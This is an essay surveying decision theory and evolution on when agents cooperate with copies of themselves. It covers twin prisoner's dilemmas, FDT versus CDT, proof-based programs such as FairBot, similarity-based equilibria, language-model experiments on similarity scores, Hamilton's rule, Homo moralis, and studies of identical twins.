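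Perplexed added that we can, in principle, discover a parent's concern for a child from the parent's choices, whereas hidden selfishness would be hard to measure. SilasBarta replied that choices never reveal values on their own. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or may like both equally and think they are more likely to get the apple. In the same way, a parent's care could come from valuing the child or from a selfish agent's view of what depends on its choice. Some people don't want children but look after them devotedly once they have them, and the participants could not agree on whether this favoured either explanation.

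SilasBarta is right that parental care alone can't settle the matter, but the argument from simplicity is weak. The selfish explanation needs one fewer value but a more unusual decision theory, and Perplexed complained that SilasBarta had not specified that theory.

The two explanations also predict different behavior in unusual cases. Suppose a mother learns that she grew up in a laboratory and that no parent ever decided whether to look after her. If she had looked after her child only because her choice was correlated with her own parents' choice, she would no longer have a reason to, whereas a mother who valued the child would continue. If the love SilasBarta describes would also persist after she learned this, it is hard to see how it differs from valuing the child.

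Comparing the same person's choices in several games can also help. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger ran a laboratory experiment on social dilemmas. They separately estimated people's concern about how their own payoff compares with others' and their "Kantian" concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Two or three types described the participants well, and every type had some Kantian concern and also disliked being ahead of others, behind them, or both. So people seem to have both motives. But a Kantian concern can itself be a value, so its presence doesn't show that people believe their choices are correlated.

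### The case for defecting against a twin

A selfish agent will cooperate with its copy only if it rejects CDT, which many philosophers think would be a mistake. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) discusses a prisoner called Twinky and her clone, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. They serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years.

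Confessing is the dominant option, as in any prisoner's dilemma, and Twinky can't affect what her clone does. Schwarz accepts that prisoners who stay silent fare better than those who confess, because clones choose alike. He thinks this is a case where an agent would be better off being irrational. On this view, silent prisoners' good results are no more a reason to stay silent than non-smokers' good health is a reason to give up smoking in the lesion case.

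A supporter of FDT replies that the lesion, unlike the clone, doesn't share the agent's way of deciding. Schwarz thinks this difference is irrelevant to what Twinky should do, but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

He also questions the claim that FDT agents do better, because whether they do depends on how we measure success. We could compare how agents do once they are in a given situation, or also count how their way of deciding affects which situations they get into. Schwarz prefers to compare results across a wide range of problems, no matter how the problems came about, and thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure.

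One commenter objected that most of the situations in which FDT agents do worse can't occur if the predictors and copies are perfect. Twinky can go free only if her clone stays silent while she confesses, and a perfect clone never does that. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect ones in mind. But selfish prisoners who stay silent can still do better on average with imperfect clones. If the clone makes the same choice with probability *m*, Twinky can expect 10 − 9*m* years if she stays silent and 5*m* if she confesses. Her expected sentence is shorter if she stays silent whenever *m* is above 5/7, about 71%. A causal theorist would not accept this calculation as a guide to choice, because it uses a different probability of the clone's silence for each of Twinky's options.

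### Changing what the twin cares about

Schwarz agrees that cooperation between twins is valuable, but he would achieve it by changing their goals. If Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, he says, staying silent would become the dominant option. He would design an agent to succeed in a world like ours by building a CDT agent that cares about others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the predictor case with the $1 million, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

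With his numbers, this solution barely works. If the clone confesses, the two prisoners serve ten years between them whether or not Twinky confesses, so she is indifferent between confessing and staying silent even if she cares about both prisoners equally. If she cares slightly less about her clone than about herself, she confesses whenever she is sure that her clone will. With *w* at one half, she stays silent only if she thinks her clone has more than a 42% chance of staying silent. Two causal reasoners who care that much about each other can therefore still spend five years each in prison.

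Another commenter objected that Schwarz's remedy gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. The commenter argued that if we may add a new value whenever a decision theory leads to a bad result, we lose any standard for judging decision theories. They compared thought experiments to the small tests that programmers run on code, and said that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody first has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

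### Where FDT itself looks doubtful

One of Schwarz's objections to FDT is a case about having children. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT led people not to have children in this situation, the man would probably not exist. So under FDT he has a child, and his life is much worse than a CDT agent's.

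One reply is that father and son can't have faced the same choice, because the son's existence depended on the father's decision and the father's own existence didn't. If the father was also thinking of his own father, then the grandfather must have faced the same choice, and so on without end. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the son has reason to believe the choices were the same. The son reasons much as parents do in SilasBarta's selfish account, where they look after their children because people who decided otherwise would have had no descendants. Anyone who finds this reasoning absurd in the son should also doubt that it explains parental care.

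Schwarz also objects that FDT requires agents to suppose something impossible, since in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact leads to silence, an agent could conclude that both prisoners would go free if FDT led to confession. Schwarz suggests that the agent should instead suppose she is the kind of agent who confesses, which is false but not impossible.

An agent can cooperate with a twin without accepting everything that follows from FDT. Schwarz describes a blackmail victim who could avoid ruin by paying $1. FDT agents refuse if the blackmailer is good enough at predicting who will pay, which Schwarz finds insane. An EDT agent also cooperates with its twin, but it pays once it has received the demand, because refusing would then be followed by ruin.

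CDT has its own difficulty with copies. Schwarz adapted a commenter's example of an aircraft with three identical autopilots that steer by majority vote. In Schwarz's version, three human pilots have the same data and vote on whether to fly on or divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. Disagreement would suggest that a cosmic ray had affected one of them, in which case it would be best to divert. Under CDT, it seems, each pilot should therefore vote to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz thought that, intuitively, the pilots should vote to fly on, and called the result perplexing. Changing their goals would not help, because all three already want the same thing, but they would fly on if they treated their votes as correlated.

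## Recognising a copy

An agent first has to work out which other agents are copies, whether it cooperates because it values its copies or because it treats its choice as theirs too. The strictest test accepts only programs with identical code. A looser test accepts any agent that runs the same decision procedure, even if its goal is different. The loosest accepts any program whose cooperation depends on the agent's own, however that program works inside. A test that is too strict excludes agents that would have cooperated, and one that is too loose admits free riders.

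### Matching code

Suppose Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma by each submitting a program that reads the other program's code and then moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest cooperative example, a two-player version of the code-matching CliqueBot. If both submit it, each gets *b* − *c*. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 0.

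This works even if Alice and Bob are causal reasoners, because Alice's program reads Bob's, so his choice of program causes her program's move. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that only Alice and Bob have to be rational here, which leaves open how a program should reason for itself.

CliqueBot resembles the "greenbeard" genes that make their carriers recognise and help one another, but it is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which adding a comment to one of two CliqueBots makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable codes, but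 the list would cover only programs the programmer had thought of, and those programs would have to accept this one in return.

### The same procedure with a different goal

A program could compare only the part of the code that makes decisions. Orthonormal's TDT agents count one another as copies in this sense, although each wants children of its own. But two agents with the same procedure can still reach different answers, because the goal is part of the problem the procedure has to solve, just as two identical calculators show different results for different sums.

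Suppose a selfish TDT agent plays the button game with a spiteful TDT agent, which wants its partner to have as few children as possible. If both press the second button rather than the first, each has three children instead of two. The selfish agent prefers that outcome and the spiteful agent does not, so neither can assume that the other will choose as it does.

The symmetry argument works in the tournament because two TDT agents could swap places and goals without changing the game. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the 2011 discussion of the puzzle, doubted that TDT should always lead agents to cooperate in games without this symmetry, because outcomes other than mutual cooperation may also be better for both agents than mutual defection.

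The button game has many such outcomes. If one agent always presses the second button and the other does so 70% of the time, they average 2.1 and 3.6 children respectively, both more than the two each would get from mutual defection. Two selfish agents in identical positions settle on three each, but agents in different positions can't use symmetry to choose an outcome. Orthonormal suggested that TDT agents of a more numerous kind might be able to hold out for more.

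Another reader replied that agents who can read each other's code don't need symmetry. Each only needs to see that the other will cooperate if it does.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues turn this idea into a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Since the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

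It is less obvious what FairBot does against itself, because each program's move depends on a proof about the other's. Suppose two people write FairBot in different ways. Let *A* be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of *B*, the first version finds it and cooperates, so *A* is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of *A*, then *B* is true.
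2. Suppose there is a proof that *A* and *B* are both true. We can extract a proof of each, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
3. The formal system can itself prove the conclusion of step 2, because it follows from the two programs' code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if such a system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. The system can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
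5. Both searches find this proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument is shorter when the two versions are identical. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, then FairBot's condition holds and it cooperates. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so FairBot does cooperate with itself.

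Two programs can cooperate by proof even if their code differs slightly, because no step of the argument depends on the programs looking alike. Each only needs to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, so their comments and programming languages can differ. Barasz and colleagues show that even two FairBots that use different formal systems can cooperate, as long as the systems share enough logic for the argument.

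Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate and defects if it finds none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same reasoning with cooperation and defection swapped.

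A real program can't search for ever. Duclaux and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally. An agent that wants to give only where its own choice makes a difference needs a further check. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. It looks for the second proof in a slightly stronger formal system. It needs that system to recognise FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof fails, because the basic system can't prove that a search will fail without assuming its own consistency.

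| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

### Free riders in a trio

Barasz and colleagues leave games with more than two players as an open problem, but their argument extends easily to the tournament. Suppose a program searches for a proof that both other players will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If there were a proof that three such programs all cooperate, all three searches would succeed, so by Löb's theorem they do cooperate. If a DefectBot replaces one of them, there is no such proof and the other two defect. This extends the strict policy to rewritten copies.

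Suppose instead that the program needs to prove only that at least one other player will cooperate. Two such programs will then cooperate even when the third player is a DefectBot. The DefectBot has eight children, as it does when it plays with two selfish TDT agents. So an agent can recognise its copies perfectly and still help a free rider. It also needs a rule for what to do when a copy and a free rider are both present.

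Proving what a program will do may be infeasible when the program is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore studies programs that simulate their opponents to see what they do. In a two-player version from 2019, the program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating anything. The programs above it in the chain copy that move, so both players cooperate.

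With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts two simulations, each of which may start two more. If ε is 1%, the process has only about a 1% chance of ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues describe two solutions. A program can simulate a single player chosen at random and copy its move. Alternatively, each program can first draw a random number of time steps, then simulate the other players only at earlier steps. This process always ends, and a program can defect if it detects any defection.

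Both methods nearly eliminate the free rider's advantage. When a DefectBot plays with two programs that each copy a random player, each copier defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 98% when ε is 1%. With time steps, the probability is 99%. The table applies these probabilities to the tournament's payoffs.

| Program in the other two places | Children of each | Children of the DefectBot |
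|---|---|---|
| Selfish TDT agent | 3 | 8 |
| CliqueBot | 2 | 2 |
| Copies a random player | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Uses time steps | 2.01 | 2.06 |

The occasional unconditional cooperation puts these programs at a disadvantage when they are rare. A program that copies a random player has only 1.98 children when it meets two DefectBots. Among copiers and DefectBots, the copiers have more children on average only once they make up about 7% of the population.

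Cooper and colleagues also prove a general result about games like the tournament, in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff. In these games, programs with time steps can sustain any combination of independent strategies that gives every player more than it could secure if the others tried to keep its payoff down. A player in the tournament can always secure two children, and full cooperation gives each player six, so the programs can sustain full cooperation.

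They can also sustain the outcome in which two players cooperate and the third defects. The cooperators then have three children each and the defector has eight. If either cooperator defected, the other would too, and both would have two. The selfish TDT agents' behaviour in mixed trios is therefore also a program equilibrium. To reject it, an agent would have to care about something beyond its own children in that trio.

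### Wider and narrower circles

The CliqueBots eventually win orthonormal's tournament, but their narrow test becomes a handicap when the population contains other programs that would cooperate. Suppose a population is 40% CliqueBots and 30% each of two versions of another program that differ only in their comments. If each version cooperates only when all three codes match, its fertility is 2 + 4(0.3)², or 2.36, while a CliqueBot's is 2.64. If the two versions instead use the strict proof test, they act as one group of 60%, their fertility rises to 3.44, and they overtake the CliqueBots.

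A reader of the 2011 puzzle noticed another advantage of cooperating with more kinds of agents. Suppose that TDT agents cooperate when they meet one copy and one CooperateBot, but defect when they meet two CooperateBots. When a TDT agent meets another TDT agent and a CooperateBot, all three cooperate and it has six children. A CliqueBot in its place would defect, as would the other TDT agent, and the CliqueBot would have five children. If TDT agents, CliqueBots and CooperateBots each make up a third of the population, they average 4.67, 4.44 and 2.67 children respectively. By the time the CooperateBots have dwindled, the TDT agents outnumber the CliqueBots and can displace them.

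Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs that play a two-player prisoner's dilemma, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and the length-limited FairBot. From random starting mixtures, every population ended in full cooperation. Only FairBots survived in some populations, but in most they coexisted with CooperateBots and a tit-for-tat program. The result depends somewhat on which programs take part, since only 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation with a set of ten. Neither simulation tests FairBot against an established clique, because the set of eight included no CliqueBot.

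Such a clique would be hard to displace. Another reader of the puzzle imagined two programs, CliqueBotA and CliqueBotB, each of which cooperates only with its own kind. In a population almost entirely of CliqueBotA, each CliqueBotA has nearly six children, while any newcomer has about two because the others give it nothing. The same is true of CliqueBotB in its own population. Only a program with CliqueBotA's code does well in the first population, and that program fails in the second. So no strategy wins in every population, however good its decision theory or its test for copies.

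Barasz and colleagues similarly point out that for any program *X*, someone could write a program that cooperates with everyone except *X*, so no program gets the best available result against every opponent. The reader who proposed the two CliqueBots added a case in which even a single population has no best strategy. A program could find the largest number in its opponent's code and cooperate if that number is bigger than one it has drawn at random. An opponent could then always do better by containing a larger number.

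### How much correlation to assume with a near-copy

Suppose that copying sometimes introduces mutations. A selfish agent that makes correlated choices still cooperates when *rb* is greater than *c*, but the strength of the correlation, *r*, depends on what the mutations do. If a mutation changes only a comment, *r* is still 1. If a mutation has turned the copy into a DefectBot with probability *m*, *r* is 1 − *m*, and the agent should press the second button when *m* is below one third. If the mutation reverses the copy's move instead, *r* is 1 − 2*m*, and *m* has to be below one sixth.

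The number of differences in the code is therefore a poor guide to *r*. CupodBot is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Duclaux and colleagues prove that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two play each other with the same limit on proof length. Two FairBots written by different people may share almost no code and still cooperate.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for agents with any degree of similarity. Each agent assumes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability *s* and otherwise keep its current strategy. At *s* = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. At *s* = 1 the agents are exact copies and must play the best strategy they could share. In the donation game, an agent that stops cooperating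 saves *c* but loses *b* with probability *s*, so full cooperation is the only equilibrium when *sb* is greater than *c*, which in their version means when *s* is above one half. They note that a causal reasoner would reject the assumption behind the definition.

The same threshold appears in a model of learning that doesn't depend on this assumption. In Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), *Parametric Open Source Games*, each player controls one number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. Each player keeps adjusting its number in whichever direction increases its own payoff. When both start by cooperating about half the time, they move towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold, which is *c*/*b* for the donation game's payoffs. The threshold determines only which way they move at first. These learners are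 selfish, but each can causally affect the other's behaviour by changing its own number.

### Cooperating on a single number

An agent may be unable to read the other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) considers programs that each receive only a single number measuring how different the two are. Its main result is that, with a suitable measure, this number is enough to sustain all the cooperative outcomes that full access to the code would allow. The number can be as simple as 0 or 1.

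In the main example, each programmer chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the measured difference between the two programs is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both programmers choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose one author lowers her threshold by a small amount δ. Her program now defects with probability 2δ, because the threshold is lower and the measured difference is larger. The other program measures the same larger difference and defects with probability δ. In the donation game, she gains 2δ*c* and loses δ*b*, so the change doesn't benefit her if *b* is at least twice *c*. With exact copies, *b* only had to be greater than *c*. The button game, where *b* is 1.5 times *c*, would support cooperation between exact copies but not between programs that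 rely on this noisy measure.

Some measures of difference allow lopsided outcomes, such as one program always cooperating while the other does so only two thirds of the time. Nesov's doubt allowed for this kind of outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can't be the best equilibrium in a symmetric game like this one if the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for copies, and reveals little about the other program when its value is high. This is because the player with the worse deal could submit a copy of the other player's program instead.

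Such equilibria can be hard to find by learning. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, with the two networks taking turns adapting to each other. The pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff was a little closer to the payoff for full cooperation than to the one for mutual defection.

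Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score and asked them to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with ten trials at each score. Six defected at 0%, began cooperating in every trial somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and the link between the two players' choices, and seldom the total welfare of both players. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players.

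A score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other player will move. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

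## What natural selection and experiments show

A tendency to help copies lasts only if agents that have it leave enough offspring that also have it. Biologists have a rule for when this happens, and it applies to orthonormal's tournament as well as to animals.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour an animal that gives up some of its own offspring to help a relative. The relative may carry the same gene for helping, so the gene can spread through the relative's offspring. Helping makes the gene more common when

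*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Hamilton also proposed a way to credit each animal with its effect on the next generation. We take the animal's offspring, subtract those it owes to other animals' help, and add those that its own help gives to others, multiplied by relatedness. Biologists call the total the animal's inclusive fitness.

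People often describe relatedness as the share of genes that two animals have in common, but the rule needs a comparison with the rest of the population. Suppose carriers of a gene make up a share *y* of the population. One carrier gives up *c* offspring so that another animal has *b* more, and that animal carries the gene with probability *p*. On average this adds *pb* − *c* carriers and *b* − *c* animals in all. The gene's share rises if

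*pb* − *c* > *y*(*b* − *c*),

which we can rearrange as

*b*(*p* − *y*)/(1 − *y*) > *c*.

This is Hamilton's rule, with relatedness equal to (*p* − *y*)/(1 − *y*). If the recipient is a random member of the population, *p* equals *y* and relatedness is 0. Gifts then go to carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their existing numbers, so the benefit doesn't offset the gene's loss from giving. If the recipient is a copy, *p* and relatedness are both 1. In the simplest case, a full sibling has an even chance of inheriting the same parental copy of the gene and is otherwise like a random member of the population. Its *p* is therefore (1 + *y*)/2, and its relatedness is one half however common the gene is.

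Relatedness is negative when the recipient is less likely than average to carry the gene. In the mixed trio of two TDT agents and a DefectBot, the trait that matters is the TDT program, whose share of the population is 1 − *x* if DefectBots have a share *x*. The other TDT agent certainly has the program, so its relatedness is 1. The DefectBot certainly doesn't, so its relatedness is

−(1 − *x*)/*x*.

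A TDT agent that cooperates gives up two children and gives three to each of the other players. By Hamilton's rule, this spreads its program when

3 − 3(1 − *x*)/*x* > 2,

which holds when *x* is above three quarters. The calculation by population share gave the same threshold, with TDT agents at one quarter.

| Share of DefectBots | Relatedness of the DefectBot | Gain or loss from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
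| 90% | −0.11 | +0.67 |
| 75% | −0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −2 |
| 25% | −3 | −8 |

When DefectBots are very common, one more of them hardly changes the population's make-up, so the agent can almost ignore the DefectBot's three children. When the population is evenly split between DefectBots and TDT agents, those three children cancel the three that go to the other TDT agent, so the cooperator gives up two children of its own with no offsetting gain.

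An agent that weighted every player's children by relatedness would follow the policy that best spreads its program. It would value its copy's children as much as its own and give the DefectBot's children a negative value, which it would have to revise as the population changed.

### Greenbeard genes

Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on how the help reaches other carriers of the gene for altruism. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms 2002) quotes Hamilton's 1975 remark that it makes no difference whether altruists live near one another because they are related, because they recognise each other, or because the gene also affects where its carriers settle.

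A greenbeard gene makes its carriers help others they recognize as carriers. Richard Dawkins named it after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Two carriers have a relatedness of 1 at that gene, even if they are strangers with nothing else in common.

CliqueBots are the programs' version of the green-beard effect, with their own code as the beard. A CliqueBot helps only when both other players have the same code. Because Omega picks agents at random, a CliqueBot is no more likely than anyone else to meet its own kind, so its entire advantage comes from recognition. When it gives, both recipients have a relatedness of 1, so the six children they gain always outweigh the two it gives up. TDT agents recognise one another just as reliably, but they also give when half of the gift goes to a DefectBot.

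Greenbeard genes have a weakness that CliqueBots lack. A mutation might produce the beard without the helping behavior. The mutant would receive as much help as a true carrier but save *c* each time it met another bearded individual, so mutants would displace the helpers. This can't happen to CliqueBots, because the code they check includes the rule for helping.

The other weakness is that helping a bearded stranger does nothing for the rest of the animal's genes, so selection can favour a gene elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the helping. A program in the tournament has no such internal conflict, because each child inherits all of its parent's code.

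### Selection and evidential choice

Skyrms, a philosopher, first compared natural selection with evidential decision theory in 1994, and he applied the comparison to Hamilton's rule in the 2002 paper. Suppose animals meet in pairs and each either cooperates or defects. If they pair up at random, cooperators and defectors have the same chance of meeting a cooperator. We therefore use the same probability to calculate each strategy's average number of offspring, just as a CDT agent uses the same *p* for both of her options. Defectors then average *c* more offspring than cooperators.

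If like tends to meet like, we need two probabilities. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability pr(C|C), and a defector meets one with probability pr(C|D). The average payoffs, as changes in numbers of offspring, are then

*b* · pr(C|C) − *c* for a cooperator, and *b* · pr(C|D) for a defector.

Cooperators do better when

[pr(C|C) − pr(C|D)]*b* > *c*.

This is again Hamilton's rule, because the difference in brackets equals relatedness as defined above. It also has the same form as the condition under which an EDT agent cooperates with her twin. Skyrms takes the calculation from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the book that set out EDT. He replaces the probability of an outcome given the agent's act with how often players of each strategy meet.

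Skyrms uses the comparison to correct a common mistake about inclusive fitness. In a 1971 paper, Hamilton suggested adding the partner's payoff, multiplied by relatedness, to each player's own. Skyrms tries this with clones in a game where two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so each player's adjusted payoff is the pair's total, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if both defect and 8 if they differ.

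If clones meet only their own kind, cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2, so cooperators take over. The adjusted game suggests instead that selection would maintain a mixture of cooperators and defectors, because each player in it does best by doing the opposite of its partner. That prediction is wrong here because the adjusted payoffs include outcomes that never occur between clones.

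Selection resembles evidential choice, but that doesn't prove EDT is correct. A causal theorist can reply, as Schwarz does about twins, that each cooperator would have done even better by defecting alone. Observing selection among perfect clones can't test this claim, because a clone that behaved differently would no longer be paired with its own kind.

Cooperating in a mixed trio is the better move for each selfish TDT agent, but TDT agents as a type can still become less common, because selection depends on how well they do relative to DefectBots across all the trios they meet.

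### Which goals survive when like meets like

Skyrms's animals have fixed strategies. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) instead considered individuals who have goals and choose rationally in pursuit of them, and asked which goals natural selection would leave in the population.

In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs to play a symmetric game. Each picks the strategy that best serves its own goal, but the number of offspring it leaves depends on its payoff in the game. Nobody can see a partner's goal, though everyone knows how common each goal is and how often individuals with the same goal are paired. A goal is evolutionarily stable if individuals who have it earn higher payoffs than a small number of newcomers with a different goal.

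The economists use an index, σ, to measure how strongly individuals tend to meet others who share their goal. Suppose individuals have either goal A or goal B, and one of the two is very rare. Then σ is the probability that an individual with goal A meets someone with goal A, minus the probability that an individual with goal B meets someone with goal A. It is 0 if pairs form at random and 1 if individuals only meet others with the same goal.

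Suppose everybody plays strategy *Y*, and a few newcomers play *X*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise. If π(*X*, *Y*) is the payoff from playing *X* against *Y*, the newcomer's average payoff is

(1 − σ)π(*X*, *Y*) + σπ(*X*, *X*).

Now suppose the residents have this same formula as their goal. They then already play a strategy that would be best for a rare newcomer, so a newcomer can match their payoff but not exceed it. Alger and Weibull prove that, under mild conditions, this goal is stable against every goal that leads to different behaviour.

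Alger and Weibull call an individual with a goal of this form *Homo moralis*. It gives some weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner played the same strategy, and the remaining weight to its actual payoff. It is selfish if κ = 0. If κ = 1, it does whatever would be best if everybody did the same, and they call it *Homo kantiensis* after Immanuel Kant. Selection favours the type whose κ equals σ.

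Unlike an agent that cares about its relatives, *Homo moralis* doesn't value its partner's payoff. The two are hard to tell apart in the donation game, because *Homo moralis* cooperates when κ*b* > *c*, and a causal reasoner that gives weight *w* to its partner's payoff cooperates when *wb* > *c*.

Altruists and *Homo moralis* can choose differently in another game, where two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. An altruist that expects its partner to choose B will also choose B, however much it cares about its partner, because choosing A would leave both with nothing. With the same expectation, *Homo moralis* scores A at 2κ and B at 1, so it chooses A if κ is above one half. In a population that plays B, rare newcomers that play A average 2σ while the residents get 1, so the newcomers spread if σ is above one half. Selection therefore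 favours switching from B to A exactly when *Homo moralis* with κ = σ would switch.

If copies met only other copies, σ would be 1 and selection would favour *Homo kantiensis*. In a twin dilemma, this agent cooperates, as a selfish TDT agent does. But it treats its partner's strategy as fixed, so it cooperates because of its goal and not its decision theory. It cooperates even with a partner it knows to be a DefectBot, because its goal does not depend on what the partner does.

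The theorem doesn't settle which goal TDT agents should have in orthonormal's tournament, because the players can read each other's code. If they couldn't tell what their partners were like, the theorem would imply that evolution favours selfishness, since Omega picks players at random and σ is therefore 0. In the 2012 working paper of the same title, Alger and Weibull note that when random partners know each other's goals, evolution usually favours goals that aren't purely selfish.

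### A simulation with imperfect recognition

Noah Topper's simulation of FDT in an evolving population falls between these cases, because its agents see a signal of their partner's type that is correct only 90% of the time. Each agent is an FDT agent, a cooperator, or a defector, which stands for a CDT agent. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. This is equivalent to a donation game in which a player who cooperates gives up 3 points to give the other player 6, with 4 points added to everyone's score.

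An FDT agent assumes that any other FDT agent that receives the same signal will make the same choice. Because the benefit is twice the cost, it cooperates if the probability that its partner is such an agent is above one half. Suppose the three types are equally common and an FDT agent sees the signal for FDT. Its partner is an FDT agent with probability 0.9, and such a partner also sees the signal for FDT with probability 0.9. The product is 0.81, so the agent cooperates. It defects after either of the other signals.

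In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Topper ran the simulation with 10,000 agents for 750 generations. In each generation he replaced 1% of the population, mostly copying high scorers and removing low scorers, and changed 0.1% of the agents to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate. They also did well in six further runs with random payoffs that kept the game a prisoner's dilemma.

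FDT agents never cooperated when the signal was at most 60% accurate, but at about 65% they eventually took over. Topper says this threshold results from his settings, and we can work out where it comes from. Once the cooperators have gone and the other two types are equally common, an FDT agent that sees the signal for FDT has a 51% chance of facing another FDT agent that has seen the same signal if the signal is 65% accurate, but only a 45% chance if it is 60% accurate.

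The result is less impressive when FDT agents start as a small minority. With mutation, they still won over 1,500 generations, but without it they stayed at about one for every nine defectors. Mutants were equally likely to become any type, so mutation pushed the population towards equal numbers of each type and helped FDT agents increase while they were rare. According to Topper's formula, FDT agents should already cooperate with one another when they make up 10% of the population, but they would score only about 0.1 points more per game than the defectors, so selection alone would work slowly.

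The simulation supports the claim that correlated choice helps a program spread when agents meet in pairs. It can't show what would happen in orthonormal's trios, where FDT agents could give to each other only by also giving to a defector.

The agents also treat the signal as if it were their only evidence. In a population of only FDT agents, each knows its partner is one, yet it still defects when it gets the wrong signal. They average 6.7 points each, but would average 7 if they acted on what they know. Topper acknowledges this odd behaviour and says a more refined model would avoid it.

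### Identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins are the closest people come to being copies of each other. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma with their own twin. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and sustained cooperation more consistently.

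This fits Hamilton's rule, because identical twins have a relatedness of 1 and fraternal twins about one half. But it doesn't explain why identical twins cooperate. They might care more about each other, or each might expect the other to think the same way. The game also lasted several rounds, so a player could cooperate to encourage the other twin to cooperate later. Segal and Hershberger looked at how close the twins felt to each other and how similar their IQs were as possible explanations.

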